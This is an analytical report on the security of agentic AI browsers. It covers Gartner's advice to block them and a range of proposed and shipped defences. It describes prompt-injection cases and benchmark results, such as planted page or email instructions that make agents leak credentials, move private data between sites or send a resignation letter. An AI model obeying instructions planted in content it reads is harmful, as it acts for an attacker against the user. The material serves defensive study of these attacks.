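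Gartner sells the full report to clients, so outsiders know it from passages quoted in the press and from Xu's public article in Computer Weekly, *Why organisations must block AI browsers*. Xu calls AI browsers a high-risk technology that is "still functionally flawed", and tells companies to block them now and run trials only when they become more secure and reliable. The press quotations are blunter. *Keep AI browsers out of your enterprise, warns Gartner*, Briefly's extract from a Computerworld story, quotes the analysts as recommending a block on "all AI browsers for the foreseeable future", partly because of risks "yet to be discovered". The UK's National Cyber Security Centre issued its own warning that month, and APH Networks' *Security Experts Warn Companies to 'Block All AI Browsers Now'* mentions both.

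### Which browsers the advice covers

According to Decision Marketing's *Gartner urges brands to block agentic AI browsers ‘now’*, Gartner's analysts define an AI browser by two features. The first is an AI sidebar that lets users summarise, search, translate and otherwise work with web content through AI services from the browser's developer. The second is an "agentic transaction capability", which lets the browser navigate websites and complete tasks by itself, especially in authenticated sessions. The analysts give Comet and Atlas as examples.

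Thurrott's *Gartner*, a news report on the advice, argued that Microsoft Edge already met this definition and that Chrome soon would. Edge was a borderline case because its Copilot sidebar did not fill in forms in the Washington tests. But Chrome gained its agent mode less than two months after Gartner's report. A company that took "all AI browsers" literally would then have had to block the world's most popular browser, or at least switch off its agent.

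The definition also has a gap. Read literally, it excludes extensions such as Claude in Chrome and OpenAI's replacement for Atlas, because their AI service doesn't come from the browser's developer. Yet every risk on Gartner's list applies to them. A company that blocked only Atlas would now be blocking a discontinued product, while its employees might still be able to install OpenAI's extension.

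### Which risks would remain if injection were solved

Infosecurity Magazine lists six risks from Gartner's report. Security Boulevard's *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban* (2025), an opinion piece that opposes the advice, quotes Gartner as calling indirect prompt injection "the primary new threat facing all agentic browsers". Yet preventing injection completely would remove only one of the six risks and reduce another.

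| Risk | Example | If injection were solved |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | Hidden instructions on a page make the agent start a payment or send out data | Gone |
| Mistaken actions | The agent fills in a form incorrectly | Unchanged |
| Stolen credentials | A phishing site deceives the agent, and an attacker uses the employee's login to get into the company | Reduced |
| Wrong purchases | The agent orders the wrong office supplies or books the wrong flight | Unchanged |
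| Training handed to the agent | An employee has the agent complete a compulsory security course | Unchanged |
| Company data sent to a cloud service | The sidebar sends the current page, open tabs or browsing history to the vendor | Unchanged |

Mistakes and wrong purchases come from the model's own faulty reasoning. Hale (2026), in *Research finds AI agents haven't quite mastered real-world browsing tasks*, reported in September that agents still weren't very good at browsing by themselves. Phishing would remain a problem because a fake page can look convincing, as Guardio's fake bank email did, without giving the model any instructions. A better model would make the problem with the training course worse because it would be more likely to pass.

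The sidebar sends data to the cloud by design. Decision Marketing quotes the analysts as warning that this increases the risk of exposure unless the company has "deliberately hardened and centrally managed" the settings. Gartner calls the resulting loss "irreversible and untraceable", according to Security Boulevard. That wording equates sending data to a vendor with losing it. Whether the company suffers harm depends on how long the vendor keeps the data, who can see it and what the contract allows. But for a hospital or a law firm, sending the data may breach a duty of confidentiality even if nobody misuses it.

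Gartner therefore has an answer to any vendor that claims to have solved injection. "Eliminating all risks is unlikely," the analysts wrote, in a passage quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, because agents will go on making mistakes. If injection were solved, though, the remaining risks would make a weaker case for a ban. Companies already use spending limits and second approvals to catch bad purchases, they can discipline employees who cheat on their training, and they review cloud services before letting staff use them. Injection is harder to manage this way because an attacker chooses what the agent does, and can choose something the company's rules don't cover.

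In Computer Weekly, Xu adds that many AI browsers keep usage data by default, sometimes for long periods, and that new software tends to have serious flaws. His example is a critical vulnerability, found in Atlas within days of its launch, that might have given attackers access to users' accounts. He doesn't identify it, but it could be the ChatGPT memory flaw that LayerX published, or the unencrypted storage of OAuth tokens on Macs, which AllMind's *Keep AI browsers out of your enterprise, warns Gartner* mentions. An OAuth token lets a program use an account without the password, so malware that read the stored tokens could use those accounts too. Either way, it was an implementation bug that OpenAI could fix.

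### The exceptions

The advice allows some use under conditions Xu sets out in his article. A company should first review the security of the AI service behind the browser. If the service fails, the company should stop employees from downloading or installing the browser. If it passes, the company should warn employees that the browser could send anything they view to the service. Employees should keep highly sensitive material out of their active tabs while using the sidebar or the agent. TechRadar's *Gartner advisory states AI browsers are NOT your friend* explains that passing the review doesn't remove the risk, because an employee can share too much just by having a sensitive document open in the same window.

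Xu would also limit trials to employees who understand AI well and to low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data or critical applications. These employees should watch the agent closely and stop it if it behaves unexpectedly. The company should turn off data retention so that the vendor can't use employees' activity to improve models, and have employees regularly delete stored histories and memories. It should also deliberately decide whether to connect the browser to company email.

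An employee who has to watch an agent do a minor task may save no time. The company could still learn from a trial how the product behaves before anything important depends on it. Gartner's restrictions on tasks are also close to Anthropic's own advice for its extension.

Xu suggests that companies experiment only with tools from suppliers they already trust. He gives Edge as an example, because many companies keep sensitive data in Microsoft 365. His advice makes sense if the main worry is sending data to an unfamiliar company. It fits less well with the warning about open tabs, because Edge's Copilot read them freely in the Washington tests.

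Several security specialists doubted that warning employees would be enough. Erich Kron of KnowBe4, which sells security training, told TechNewsWorld that companies would have to keep repeating the warning or people would get absorbed in their work and forget it. Chris Hutchins, a healthcare data consultant, thought it might be unrealistic to expect people to change their habits when they see no harm in sharing the data they work with. A warning also doesn't stop an attack that arrives in an email the employee has good reason to open.

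### How long the block should last

"For now" could mean a long time. According to Thurrott, Gartner expects it to take "years, not months" just to understand the potential risks. The analysts add that organisations with low risk tolerance may need to block the browsers for longer.

Most companies could lift the block once knowledge and controls had improved enough. An organisation that can't tolerate even occasional mistakes would have to keep it indefinitely, because the analysts expect agents to go on making them. A bank, for example, might decide that no agent should ever have access to its payment system, however well the agent resists hostile pages.

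Xu's article lists conditions for lifting the block, such as proven safeguards, central management and a framework for governing the tools, but doesn't specify what would count as proof. A company could reasonably treat the 0% attack success rate Anthropic reported for Opus 5 as grounds for lifting the block, or wait for someone outside Anthropic to confirm it. Products may also change faster than Gartner's estimate allows for. Atlas, one of Gartner's two main examples, lasted less than ten months.

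### The objection that bans don't last

Javvad Malik of KnowBe4 told Infosecurity Magazine that blanket bans are "rarely sustainable long-term strategies". He recommends that companies assess the AI services behind these browsers and adopt them in a measured way. Security Boulevard predicts that employees will find workarounds, and that someone who wants to automate compulsory training will find or build another tool. Randolph Barr, the security chief at Cequence Security, says in TechNewsWorld that the browsers also reach work less deliberately, when people try them at home, get used to them, and bring the habit to work through personal devices or browser sync.

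Gartner's research partly supports this objection. Seraphic Security's *Why Focus on Securing Browsers Not Forcing Secure Browsers* quotes a Gartner report of 13 October 2025, which found that "most organizations have not been able to dictate a single browser". The report predicted that Comet and its competitors would make employees want more browsers. Seven weeks later, other Gartner analysts told companies to block all AI browsers.

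The two positions are compatible, however. It is much easier to keep a few programs off company computers than to make everyone use the same browser. Malik objects to long-term bans, whereas Gartner presents its block as temporary for most companies. Even an imperfect ban reduces the number of agents running in employees' work accounts.

Personal devices are the main gap in a block on AI browsers. In *With AI browsers, IT pros consider a severe strategy* (Hurley, 2025), Jason Rebholz, who runs the AI-agent security company Evoke Security, says employees should be able to reach Slack, Teams, email and other sensitive systems only from an approved company device with monitoring. If a company enforces this, an agent on a home computer can't get into those accounts.

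The objection is stronger against an indefinite ban. Neon Cyber's *Quantifying Shadow AI Risk in the Browser* (2026), based on a May survey of 227 American knowledge workers who use AI at work, reports that they go outside company policy to get newer and faster tools. Rebholz suggests finding out why an employee wants an AI browser, then offering a tool that has the same capabilities but that the company can control. An organisation that plans to block AI browsers for years will probably also have to offer such alternatives, based on what its employees need.

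### The objection that agents are already in office software

Security Boulevard argues that Gartner's advice addresses only part of a wider problem, because all AI agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, whether or not they run in a browser. "You can ban Comet and Atlas, but you cannot ban Microsoft," the article says. Microsoft 365 Copilot works inside Word, Excel and Outlook. Slack has agents that search conversations and take actions, and Zoom has an assistant that joins meetings. Employees also already paste confidential documents into chatbots.

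The best reply is that an assistant built into one workplace application can work mainly with that application's data, under permissions the company has set, while a browser agent has no such limit. Office assistants still carry a real risk, since Outlook also receives emails from strangers, but that is a reason to restrict them too rather than to accept a more powerful agent.

An employee who pastes a document into a chatbot has to choose it and copy it, but a sidebar can capture internal tools, credentials or confidential documents "without the user realizing it", as the technology author MJ Kaufmann told TechNewsWorld. Training is more likely to prevent a deliberate act than one the employee doesn't notice, though a pasted document may do just as much damage once it has left the company.

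Even so, the objection has become stronger since Gartner published its advice, because Google and Microsoft have put agents into browsers that many companies officially support. A list of banned browsers no longer separates products with agents from those without. To follow Gartner's advice, a company now has to control individual features and extensions, which is closer to what Security Boulevard recommended.

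### The objection that companies can't inspect the AI service

Gartner's first exception depends on a review of the service behind the browser. Will Tran of Spin.AI, which sells security for online business software, told TechNewsWorld that such a review is extremely hard because vendors won't let customers audit a model's internal workings, its training data or how it processes prompts. Akhil Verghese, who runs the AI consultancy Krazimo, said that browser makers reveal little about what happens to data before it reaches the AI provider, and that their terms may change later.

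A company can learn a lot about an AI browser without examining its model. It can ask where the service stores data, how long it keeps the data, whether it uses the data for training, and which independent auditors have checked the answers. The first answers are sometimes enough to reject a product. In November 2025, Hurley reported that the enterprise version of Atlas let administrators disable agent mode, but that OpenAI listed certification coverage and IP allowlists (which restrict access to approved network addresses) as "not covered yet". A company that required either could have rejected Atlas for that reason alone.

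Perplexity said that Comet stored browsing history, searches and AI interactions on the user's device with end-to-end encryption. A reviewer would still need to know what the browser sends to a server while the assistant is working.

Tran and Verghese are right that a review of this kind can't show whether a hostile page will mislead the model. To find out, the company would have to attack the product in a test or rely on someone who has. But if their objection succeeds, it strengthens Gartner's main recommendation, because a browser that nobody can assess doesn't qualify for the exception and the company should keep it blocked.

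Before Gartner published its report, Opera had challenged the idea that these browsers are unusually hard to control. Its head of security, Pawel Kurzelewski, told Hurley that agentic browsers use the same technology as ordinary browsers, which IT departments can fully manage. If a human can't bypass a security measure, he argued, "neither can an automated agent". This is largely true of measures that block an action for everyone, such as a ban on uploading files. But employees may have legitimate reasons to forward an email or share a document, and a rule that lets them do so will usually also let a misled agent do it for an attacker.

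### Whether Gartner has changed its advice in 2026

Gartner does not appear to have revised the advice publicly. *企業がAIブラウザを当面禁止すべき理由* (Xu, 2026), a Japanese translation of Xu's article published on 20 February, still tells companies to block AI browsers. A note at the end dates the original to January. *Prisma Browser* (Palo Alto Networks, 2026), a post promoting the company's own managed browser, cited the advice as recent on 23 March. Gartner may have told its clients something different since then.

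In February 2026, Gartner published a market guide to a possible alternative, the secure enterprise browser. Mirolyubov and Watts, two of the three analysts behind the advice to block AI browsers, wrote the guide with Max Taggett. Gartner's *Secure Enterprise Browsers Reviews and Ratings* defines a secure enterprise browser as a centrally managed browser, plug-in or extension that enforces a company's security policies.

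The guide's public extracts contain very little about AI and nothing about browser agents. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Gartner® Market Guide for Secure Enterprise Browsers* (2026) forecasts that 25% of organisations will add at least one such product to their remote-access tools by 2028, up from about 10% today, and that 30% of enterprises will use the technology to audit and control browser extensions by 2029. The second forecast is relevant to agents installed as extensions, though the extract doesn't make that connection. Google's *Complimentary 2026 Gartner® Market Guide for Secure Enterprise Browsers* (2026) mentions a "shift toward AI-specific security features" without describing them. Gartner (2025) had already forecast the 25% figure in April 2025, before Comet or Atlas came out, so agentic browsers don't seem to have changed its expectations for this market.

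According to Seraphic Security, which sells a secure enterprise browser, Gartner says in the October 2025 report that these browsers should let companies inspect the prompts employees send to AI services and the responses they receive, then apply policies to both. Gartner also warns companies not to replace their other security controls with these products.

Gartner advises companies to block AI browsers, but its list of secure enterprise browsers includes Chrome Enterprise and Microsoft Edge for Business, and the consumer versions of both now contain agents. A company can follow both sets of advice by using a managed edition with the agent switched off, if the edition allows it.

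### Whether companies are blocking these products

The available figures measure how many companies have employees who use AI tools, but not how many have banned agentic browsers. The security company Cyberhaven reported in October 2025 that 27.7% of organisations had at least one user with Atlas installed, according to Briefly. The share was 67% in technology, 50% in pharmaceuticals and 40% in finance. Atlas had been out for ten days at most, and only for Macs. However, a single installation was enough for an organisation to be counted, and the figures don't show whether the employer had approved it. They predate Gartner's advice, so they can't show whether anyone followed it.

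The evidence of bans is anecdotal. Rebholz told Hurley in November 2025 that he had seen organisations refusing to allow AI browsers or "veering towards the path of not allowing it". He attributed this to a lack of visibility, which left security teams to allow either everything or nothing. By contrast, Anthony Oren, the chief executive of Nero Consulting, used Atlas himself and encouraged his employees to use it. He taught them about the risks and blocked specific apps only when security required it.

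The largest survey comes from the research firm Omdia, which questioned 400 IT and cybersecurity professionals in North America for Google. Knuth (2026), in *Securing AI Usage Starts in the Browser*, reports that 92% of organisations let employees use public generative AI applications, and that 92% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about data leaking through unsanctioned AI applications or browsers. Knuth gives no figure for organisations that block agentic browsers. It can't be inferred from the share that allow generative AI, because a company can let its staff type questions into a chatbot and still refuse to let an agent act in their accounts.

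## The conditions critics set for safe use, and whether products meet them

Gartner's conditions concern how a company reviews and manages an agentic browser. Brave, Trail of Bits and the University of Washington researchers propose changes to the browser itself. Chaikin and Sahib listed four in Brave's August 2025 post on Comet:

1. The browser separates the user's instructions from the page's content.
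2. An independent check compares each action the model proposes with the user's request.
3. The user approves any action that affects security or privacy.
4. The browser keeps agentic browsing apart from ordinary browsing.

### Separating instructions and checking actions

Labelling the page's text places no burden on the user, but the model may still follow instructions in it. CaMeL offers stricter separation because the model that plans the task never receives the page. Trail of Bits explains that CaMeL also tags each piece of data with its source and permitted recipients. If a hostile page causes the system to try to email a confidential document to a stranger, ordinary code checks the recipient against the tags and blocks the email.

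This kind of separation wouldn't stop false information. The quarantined model could still read that Gagarin walked on the moon and repeat it in a summary. The separation also means the agent can handle fewer open-ended requests.

An independent check would probably have caught Brave's attack on Comet, but not the purchase from Guardio's fake Walmart shop. A checker may also be unable to tell what an action will do, because the same click command can follow a link or delete an account, as *SPIDES* points out. If the checker reads the page to find out which, the page can mislead it too. Checking also makes the user wait, and it blocks some harmless actions because the original request was vague.

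### Requiring approval

Chaikin and Sahib give two examples of sensitive actions. The browser should always ask the user right before the agent sends an email, and the agent should never click through a warning about an insecure connection by itself.

In the Comet attack, a confirmation prompt before the last step would have shown the user that the agent was about to post their email address and a password on Reddit. A confirmation prompt for sending messages wouldn't have stopped the Fellou attack, which put the stolen data in a web address. To prevent that kind of attack, the browser would also have to ask before opening pages, and opening pages is most of what an agent does.

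Brave's post says that "the model" should require this approval, but the Fellou attack is a good reason to have ordinary code require it instead. Roesner and Kohlbrenner want browsers to ensure that only a real user can take certain sensitive actions, for example through a secure part of the interface.

### Keeping the agent away from the user's accounts

Brave's fourth condition is that users cannot enter agentic mode by accident and that the agent gets only the permissions its task requires. Trail of Bits recommends a stricter version as a short-term measure, in which the agent's tools run in a separate or stripped-down browser with no access to the user's cookies, history or stored site data.

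In a browser like that, the Comet attack would have stopped at Gmail's sign-in page. An attacker also couldn't use the agent to log the user's main browser in to the attacker's account, or to fill its history with illegal websites. But the agent could still repeat false information or leak what the user typed in the chat.

Trail of Bits accepts that an agent loses much of its convenience without access to the user's existing logins. The user could log in again inside the agent's browser when a task requires it, but that takes effort and exposes the account again. Another option is to replace the agent's general tools with a separate tool for each service, such as Gmail. A browser might need dozens of these tools, and they would be little help on an unfamiliar website.

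Isolation removes private data from Willison's lethal trifecta. Removing either of the other two parts would also prevent theft, but browsing is hard without them. To remove untrusted content, the user would have to limit the agent to pages that no attacker can write on. Anthropic advises users to start with websites they trust and to avoid those with user-generated content from unknown sources. Following this advice strictly would rule out Reddit, product reviews and most inboxes.

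To remove outside communication, the browser would have to stop the agent from submitting forms and opening addresses it composed. The agent could then summarise a page about flights but couldn't book a flight.

### A same-origin policy for the agent

Trail of Bits' main long-term proposal restricts outside communication only after the agent has read something. The browser would keep a list of the origins that had contributed to the conversation and apply three rules:

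- If the list is empty, the agent can send requests anywhere.
- If it contains one origin, the agent can send requests only to that origin.
- If it contains more than one, the agent can't send any requests, because nobody can tell which origin influenced the model.

Each file counts as a separate origin. Web search counts as several, since the results contain text from many sites.

These rules would have stopped the attack on Comet early. After reading the Reddit discussion, the agent would have been able to send requests only to Reddit, so it couldn't have opened the user's Perplexity account or Gmail. The rules would not stop an attack that stays within one site, such as an Instagram message that gets the agent to copy private conversations into another Instagram chat.

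Trail of Bits calls this approach "flexible and efficient when well-designed". Taken literally, though, the rules would make an agent nearly useless for Brave's example of booking a flight to London. An agent that began with a web search could not open any airline's website, and one that began on an airline's website could not compare fares at another airline.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner suggest research directions rather than a finished rule. These include isolating agents by origin, recording where each piece of information came from, and tracking or limiting what moves between origins. A browser that tracked information this way could let an agent visit two airlines' sites and restrict only what the agent carried between them.

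### SOPBench and SOPGuard

In June 2026, Xilong Wang and four colleagues tested a version of this idea in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*. They first built SOPBench, a benchmark that measures how often agents carry private data from one site to another. It pairs ten kinds of site that hold private data, such as banks and pharmacies, with five where an agent might enter it, such as Reddit and Google Forms. Nearly all the pages are imitations.

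In each run, the user gave the agent a task that involved private data, then an ordinary task on the second site, such as replying to a comment. An attacker had planted instructions there telling the agent to write the private data into the page. The researchers counted a violation only if the agent wrote exactly the data the attacker wanted.

The researchers ran each of the 50 pairings only three times on Atlas and on Comet, because a person had to operate both by hand. Their results add up to 99 violations in 150 runs for Atlas, 92 in 150 for Comet with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 100 in 150 for Comet with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Three runs are too few to judge any one pairing, but the totals are far too high to blame on chance.

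The researchers could test BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, 100 times for each pairing of data source and destination. With GPT-5.4, the violation rate ranged from 3% for data from a human-resources site written to Reddit to 100% for nine of the ten kinds of data written to Google Forms. For airline data written to Reddit, the rate rose from 11% with hand-written attacks to 43% when a program refined the attacks' wording.

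These rates apply when the private data is already in the agent's history, which favours the attacker. A real attacker would have to wait for a user whose agent already holds such data, or first get the agent to fetch it.

BrowserOS also moved private data without any attacker. The researchers embedded a page with private data in a frame and asked the agent to summarise the surrounding page and type the summary into a box. The agent included the private data in the summary every time, with all three models tested. The researchers saw no violations when the agent had visited the private page earlier and nobody had planted instructions.

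They then added a defence called SOPGuard to BrowserOS. It works as follows:

1. SOPGuard labels everything the agent reads with the origin it came from.
2. When the agent produces new text, such as a summary of two pages, the model identifies which earlier items it used. The new text inherits their labels.
3. Before the agent types text into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with the page's origin.
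4. If any label differs, SOPGuard stops the agent and shows the user a prompt that names the origins involved. The agent continues only if the user approves.

SOPGuard reduced the violation rate to zero in the benchmark's standard tests. It had no statistically significant effect on how well BrowserOS did its tasks. On one test of web tasks, BrowserOS with GPT-5.4 scored 0.328 without SOPGuard and 0.324 with it. SOPGuard made tasks take 2.07% to 5.79% longer.

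The researchers also tried a simpler approach that labels new text with every origin in the agent's history. It was much less accurate, and would interrupt the user for transfers that never happened. Trail of Bits' rules are based on the same cautious assumption, that any page the agent has read may have influenced its output. SOPGuard avoids most false alarms by having the model work out which pages influenced the output, but an attacker can design a page to mislead the model about that too. When the researchers wrote such attacks, the violation rate rose slightly, and the automated attacks needed many more attempts.

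SOPGuard shows that a browser can detect most transfers between sites without slowing the agent much. Users wouldn't necessarily be safe, because a transfer that the user approves doesn't count as a violation. The comparison also provides little evidence about how disruptive SOPGuard's interruptions would be. According to *SPIDES*, SOPBench has no harmless tasks that require moving data between sites, and those are the tasks SOPGuard would disrupt most. SOPGuard runs its check when the agent types text, so a browser would need a similar check for web addresses.

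As an alternative, the researchers tested programs that scan pages for planted instructions, with poor results. Perplexity's BrowseSafe missed 41% to 64% of hostile pages, depending on the kind of site, and wrongly flagged 7% to 39% of harmless ones. Another detector, WARD, missed at most 2% but wrongly flagged at least 26%.

### Boundaries within a site

A shop's order button and its customer reviews come from the same site, so isolating sites from each other can't stop a hostile review from getting an agent to press the button. *SPIDES*, a design published in October 2026 by researchers mostly at Microsoft, separates the parts of a page instead. Website operators mark which parts they vouch for, which parts strangers wrote, and which sites may receive each piece of private data. The user keeps a list of trusted operators.

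The browser replaces strangers' text with a placeholder before the model sees the page. The model can request the hidden text, but the browser then requires the user's approval for any click or form submission on a trusted site, where the user might have an account. A second model with no tools can summarise the text without triggering this restriction.

The researchers tested their design, SPIDES, on 28 linked websites with 56 attacks. They assumed the worst case, in which an attacker's instructions would control any model they reached. SPIDES stopped every attack, while 53.2% to 73.2% succeeded against SOPGuard, depending on the model. This result is consistent with SOPGuard's zero on its own benchmark, which covered only data moving between sites, because the new test also included theft within a site and unauthorised actions in the user's accounts.

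SPIDES completed between 67.1% and 86.1% of harmless tasks. With GPT-5.6 Sol it completed about 86%, compared with about 91% for an agent with no defence. With Claude Opus 5.5 it did better than the unprotected agent, partly because SPIDES hid passwords and other private material from the model, which then refused fewer tasks. The estimated cost of running the models roughly doubled, to between $0.37 and $1.42 per task.

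Website operators would bear the larger burden, because they would have to label their pages and keep the labels correct. *SPIDES* compares this labeling to the accessibility labels that many sites already provide. But an operator who gets a label wrong can leave private data unprotected, and a browser maker can't fix that alone.

### What the products provide

According to OpenAI's help page, which Willison quoted when Atlas launched, the browser's agent could not use saved passwords or autofill data, or read the user's files. In logged-out mode it started without the user's cookies and could log in to an account only with specific approval. Sahib, who leads privacy and security at Brave, writes in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations, though he doesn't list them. Logged-out mode comes close to Brave's fourth condition, but Roesner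 and Kohlbrenner found that once a user switched to the logged-in state, the setting persisted.

Google Cloud explains that Chrome's user alignment critic, which Google isolates from untrusted content, analyses only an action's metadata and can veto the action. After a veto, the agent must make a new plan or return control to the user, according to CyberInsider's *Google launches new security architecture for AI agents in Chrome*.

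Chrome also has Agent Origin Sets, which limit the agent to sites related to its task and make some of those sites read-only. This should stop the agent from typing stolen data into a page it was only supposed to read. The limit is looser than Trail of Bits' rules because the agent can still act after reading several sites. If a task involves both a forum and the user's email, an attacker could still post a comment telling the agent to move data between them. The agent needs the user's approval to make purchases or visit banking or medical sites, according to AiNews' *Google Explains How Chrome Secures Agentic AI Features With Human Oversight Guardrails*.

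Anthropic's help pages are inconsistent about whether Claude in Chrome can visit financial sites. According to a July 2026 version of the safety page, Claude can't open adult or known pirate sites and asks permission before opening financial ones. But in September, the troubleshooting page still listed banking and other financial sites among the categories blocked by default.

The extension has three permission modes. In the strictest, "Manually approve", Claude asks before each action, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*. The Cowork side panel starts in "Automatically approve". The Chrome Web Store's *Claude* listing says Claude will still ask before some irreversible or harmful actions, such as a purchase.

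| Safeguard | Condition it addresses | How it works | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, logged-out mode (retired) | Isolation | The agent starts without the user's logins | The user can switch to the logged-in state, which persists |
| Atlas, supervised mode (retired) | Approval | The agent pauses on sites such as banks unless the user is watching | Attacks on other sites, and users who watch but don't notice |
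| Chrome, user alignment critic | Checking actions | A second model can veto an action | Harmful actions that fit the request |
| Chrome, Agent Origin Sets | Separation of sites | The agent can reach only sites related to its task, and can only read some of them | Transfers between sites that the task requires |
| Claude in Chrome, site restrictions | Isolation, in part | Claude can't open some sites and may need permission for others | Email, work accounts and most other logins |
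| Claude in Chrome, confirmation prompts | Approval | Claude asks before every action or only before certain ones, depending on the mode | Actions that Claude takes without asking in automatic mode |
| Brave Leo, separate profile | Isolation | The agent can't reach the cookies of the user's main profile | Any account the user logs in to inside the agent's profile |

Of the three products in the table that are still available, only Leo keeps the agent away from the user's everyday logins by default. Zenity Labs complained that the December 2025 version of Claude in Chrome was always logged in to every site where the user was logged in, with no setting to change this.

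Chrome's design, as Google describes it, addresses the most conditions. Google had described its critic and Agent Origin Sets by the end of 2025, yet Zenity demonstrated a takeover of Gemini in Chrome the following August. It isn't clear which of these safeguards, if any, the attack had to bypass.

### Whether users read what they approve

Nearly every design above leaves the hardest decisions to the user. SOPGuard shows the same kind of prompt whether an agent is stealing an address or sending it to a friend at the user's request. *SPIDES* assumes an ideal user who can always tell harmless requests from unsafe ones. Its system asked for approval an average of 1.84 times per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard. At the higher rate, someone who gave an agent 20 tasks a day would see about 37 prompts, and on most days none of them would involve an attack.

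Roesner and Kohlbrenner argue that browsers can't rely on users to pay attention. They cite user studies from 2007, 2008 and 2010, including one on browsers' phishing warnings and one on how people use User Account Control, the Windows feature that asks permission before a program makes major changes. They conclude that people don't reliably notice or act on warnings, and that frequent prompts lead to less secure behaviour.

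None of these studies involved an AI agent, so they don't measure how many users would approve a theft. A prompt stating that an agent is about to send a bank balance to an unknown website might get more attention than a technical warning. But someone who has handed a task to an agent has already decided not to follow each step. Gal Weizman of Forever Security told Help Net Security in October 2026 that "everyone just hits 'Trust'" when an AI coding tool prompts users to choose whether to trust a project.

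Zenity Labs warns of "approval fatigue", in which users tire of prompts and switch to the mode without them. It offers no data, but users of the Cowork side panel never have to make that switch.

A browser can reduce the number of prompts by asking for approval once, at the start. In the version that Zenity Labs examined, Claude proposed a plan describing its actions and listing the websites it expected to visit. This helps because the user can approve the plan before the agent has read anything hostile. But it works only if the browser holds the agent to the plan, which didn't happen when Claude made its unplanned visit to Wikipedia. That visit was harmless, but a visit to an attacker's site would have broken the plan in the same way.

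As an alternative, Trail of Bits considered asking users to review the text that goes into the model. The browser would show exactly what the model receives, including anything hidden on the page. Trail of Bits thinks this could work for short passages, but expects users to accept long documents without reading them, which it calls "security theater".

When Atlas launched, Willison complained that its main defence seemed to be "expecting the user to carefully watch what agent mode is doing at all times!" But two months later, in December 2025, he watched Claude in Chrome "like a hawk" as it found a Cloudflare setting he had forgotten.

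The setting let pages on other domains load files from part of his website. He first thought it was in his storage service, and he finds Cloudflare's dashboard very hard to navigate. Claude explained what the rule did and told him where to change it.

Almost everything about this session made it safer than typical use. Willison knew what to look for, and the task was short and involved one website. He had asked Claude only to find something, so any attempt to change a setting would have stood out. The dashboard showed mostly his own settings, so an attacker had few places to plant instructions.

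Watching Claude was worthwhile because it could find the setting faster than Willison could. Watching would make less sense for a task the user could do just as quickly alone. Willison had found Atlas's agent mode slow, comparing it to "a first-time computer user" learning to use a mouse.

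## The vendors' general rebuttals and the critics' own interests

OpenAI defended its browser in general terms twice in 2025. It accepted that some attacks on browser agents would work, but argued that overlapping defences and quick fixes could keep the harm small.

### Layered defence and fast repair

On 22 October 2025, the day after Atlas came out, OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, posted a statement about it on X. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, quoted the statement at length and answered it point by point. Stuckey said that OpenAI had tested the product extensively by attacking it, rewarded the model in training for ignoring malicious instructions, and built systems to detect and block attacks. He still called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem" and expected adversaries to spend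 a lot of time and money on it.

Willison liked the rapid response best, because OpenAI can watch its entire user base for new attacks, so a successful one should have only a short time to spread. He had less faith in the overlapping safeguards, because in application security "99% is a failing grade" and a motivated attacker will look for the remaining 1%.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), published on 22 December, explains how the company tried to find attacks before criminals did. It trained a language model to attack the browser agent, using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own successes and failures. The process works like this:

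1. The attacking model writes an injection and sends it to a simulator.
2. The simulator runs the browser agent against the injection and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
3. The attacking model uses the record to revise its text, and repeats the test several times before settling on a final version.
4. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent on the attacks that worked, and uses the records to improve its monitoring and other safeguards.

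In one attack found this way, an email in the user's inbox contained instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI says its attacking model could lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps and found strategies that had not appeared in human testing or outside reports. OpenAI retrained the agent and released the new version to all Atlas users.

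This is a better argument than a promise to try harder, because OpenAI can see reasoning that it hides from outsiders and has far more computing power than most attackers. Since users' agents share a model, the same wording may fool all of them, but one update can then protect them all, whereas people have to learn to recognise scams individually.

But OpenAI published no success rate from before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much it helped. It also didn't say how long a repair usually takes. The WhatsApp attack that Zenity reported in January 2026 was still unfixed in August, according to SecurityWeek. This suggests that retraining is a poor remedy when an attack uses something the agent is supposed to do, though one slow repair doesn't show that the others were slow.

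A layer also has to switch on when the user needs it. Willison tried Atlas's supervised mode, which Stuckey called "Watch Mode", on GitHub and an online bank. Both times, the agent carried on after he switched to another application. The test was informal and took place just after the launch, and OpenAI may have fixed the problem since.

Other vendors make similar arguments. Google points to its red teams, its payments to outsiders who report flaws, and its real-time processing of data from around the world, which it says lets it stop threats "before they can impact users". Anthropic is more guarded. It wrote in November 2025 that even a 1% attack success rate was a meaningful risk. Perplexity's researchers want at least one layer of ordinary code that blocks prohibited actions whatever the model produces.

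Perplexity's version is the strongest of these, because a rule in code can block an attack nobody has found yet. OpenAI wrote that the nature of prompt injection makes "deterministic security guarantees challenging". It is hard to guarantee that the model will ignore every malicious instruction, but easier to guarantee that a misled agent can't take a particular action, as Mozilla's action firewall aims to do.

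### What OpenAI's concession does to the argument

OpenAI also conceded in the December post that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved. In *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, Nolan (2025) wrote that this raised questions about whether agents can ever operate safely on the open web.

The concession largely settles the critics' first claim in their favour.

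Critics also lose something if everyone agrees that some injections will work, because one more successful demonstration then adds little. The case then depends on how often attacks succeed, what they reach and how long the vulnerabilities stay open, and the vendors hold most of that information.

OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams, which nobody expects to eliminate and which don't stop people from using the web. Kohlbrenner partly accepts the comparison. He told the University of Washington that these are to some extent the same attacks used on people, but that agents remain open to "attacks that human users wouldn't fall for". The resignation letter is a good example, since few human assistants would resign on their employer's behalf because of instructions in an email.

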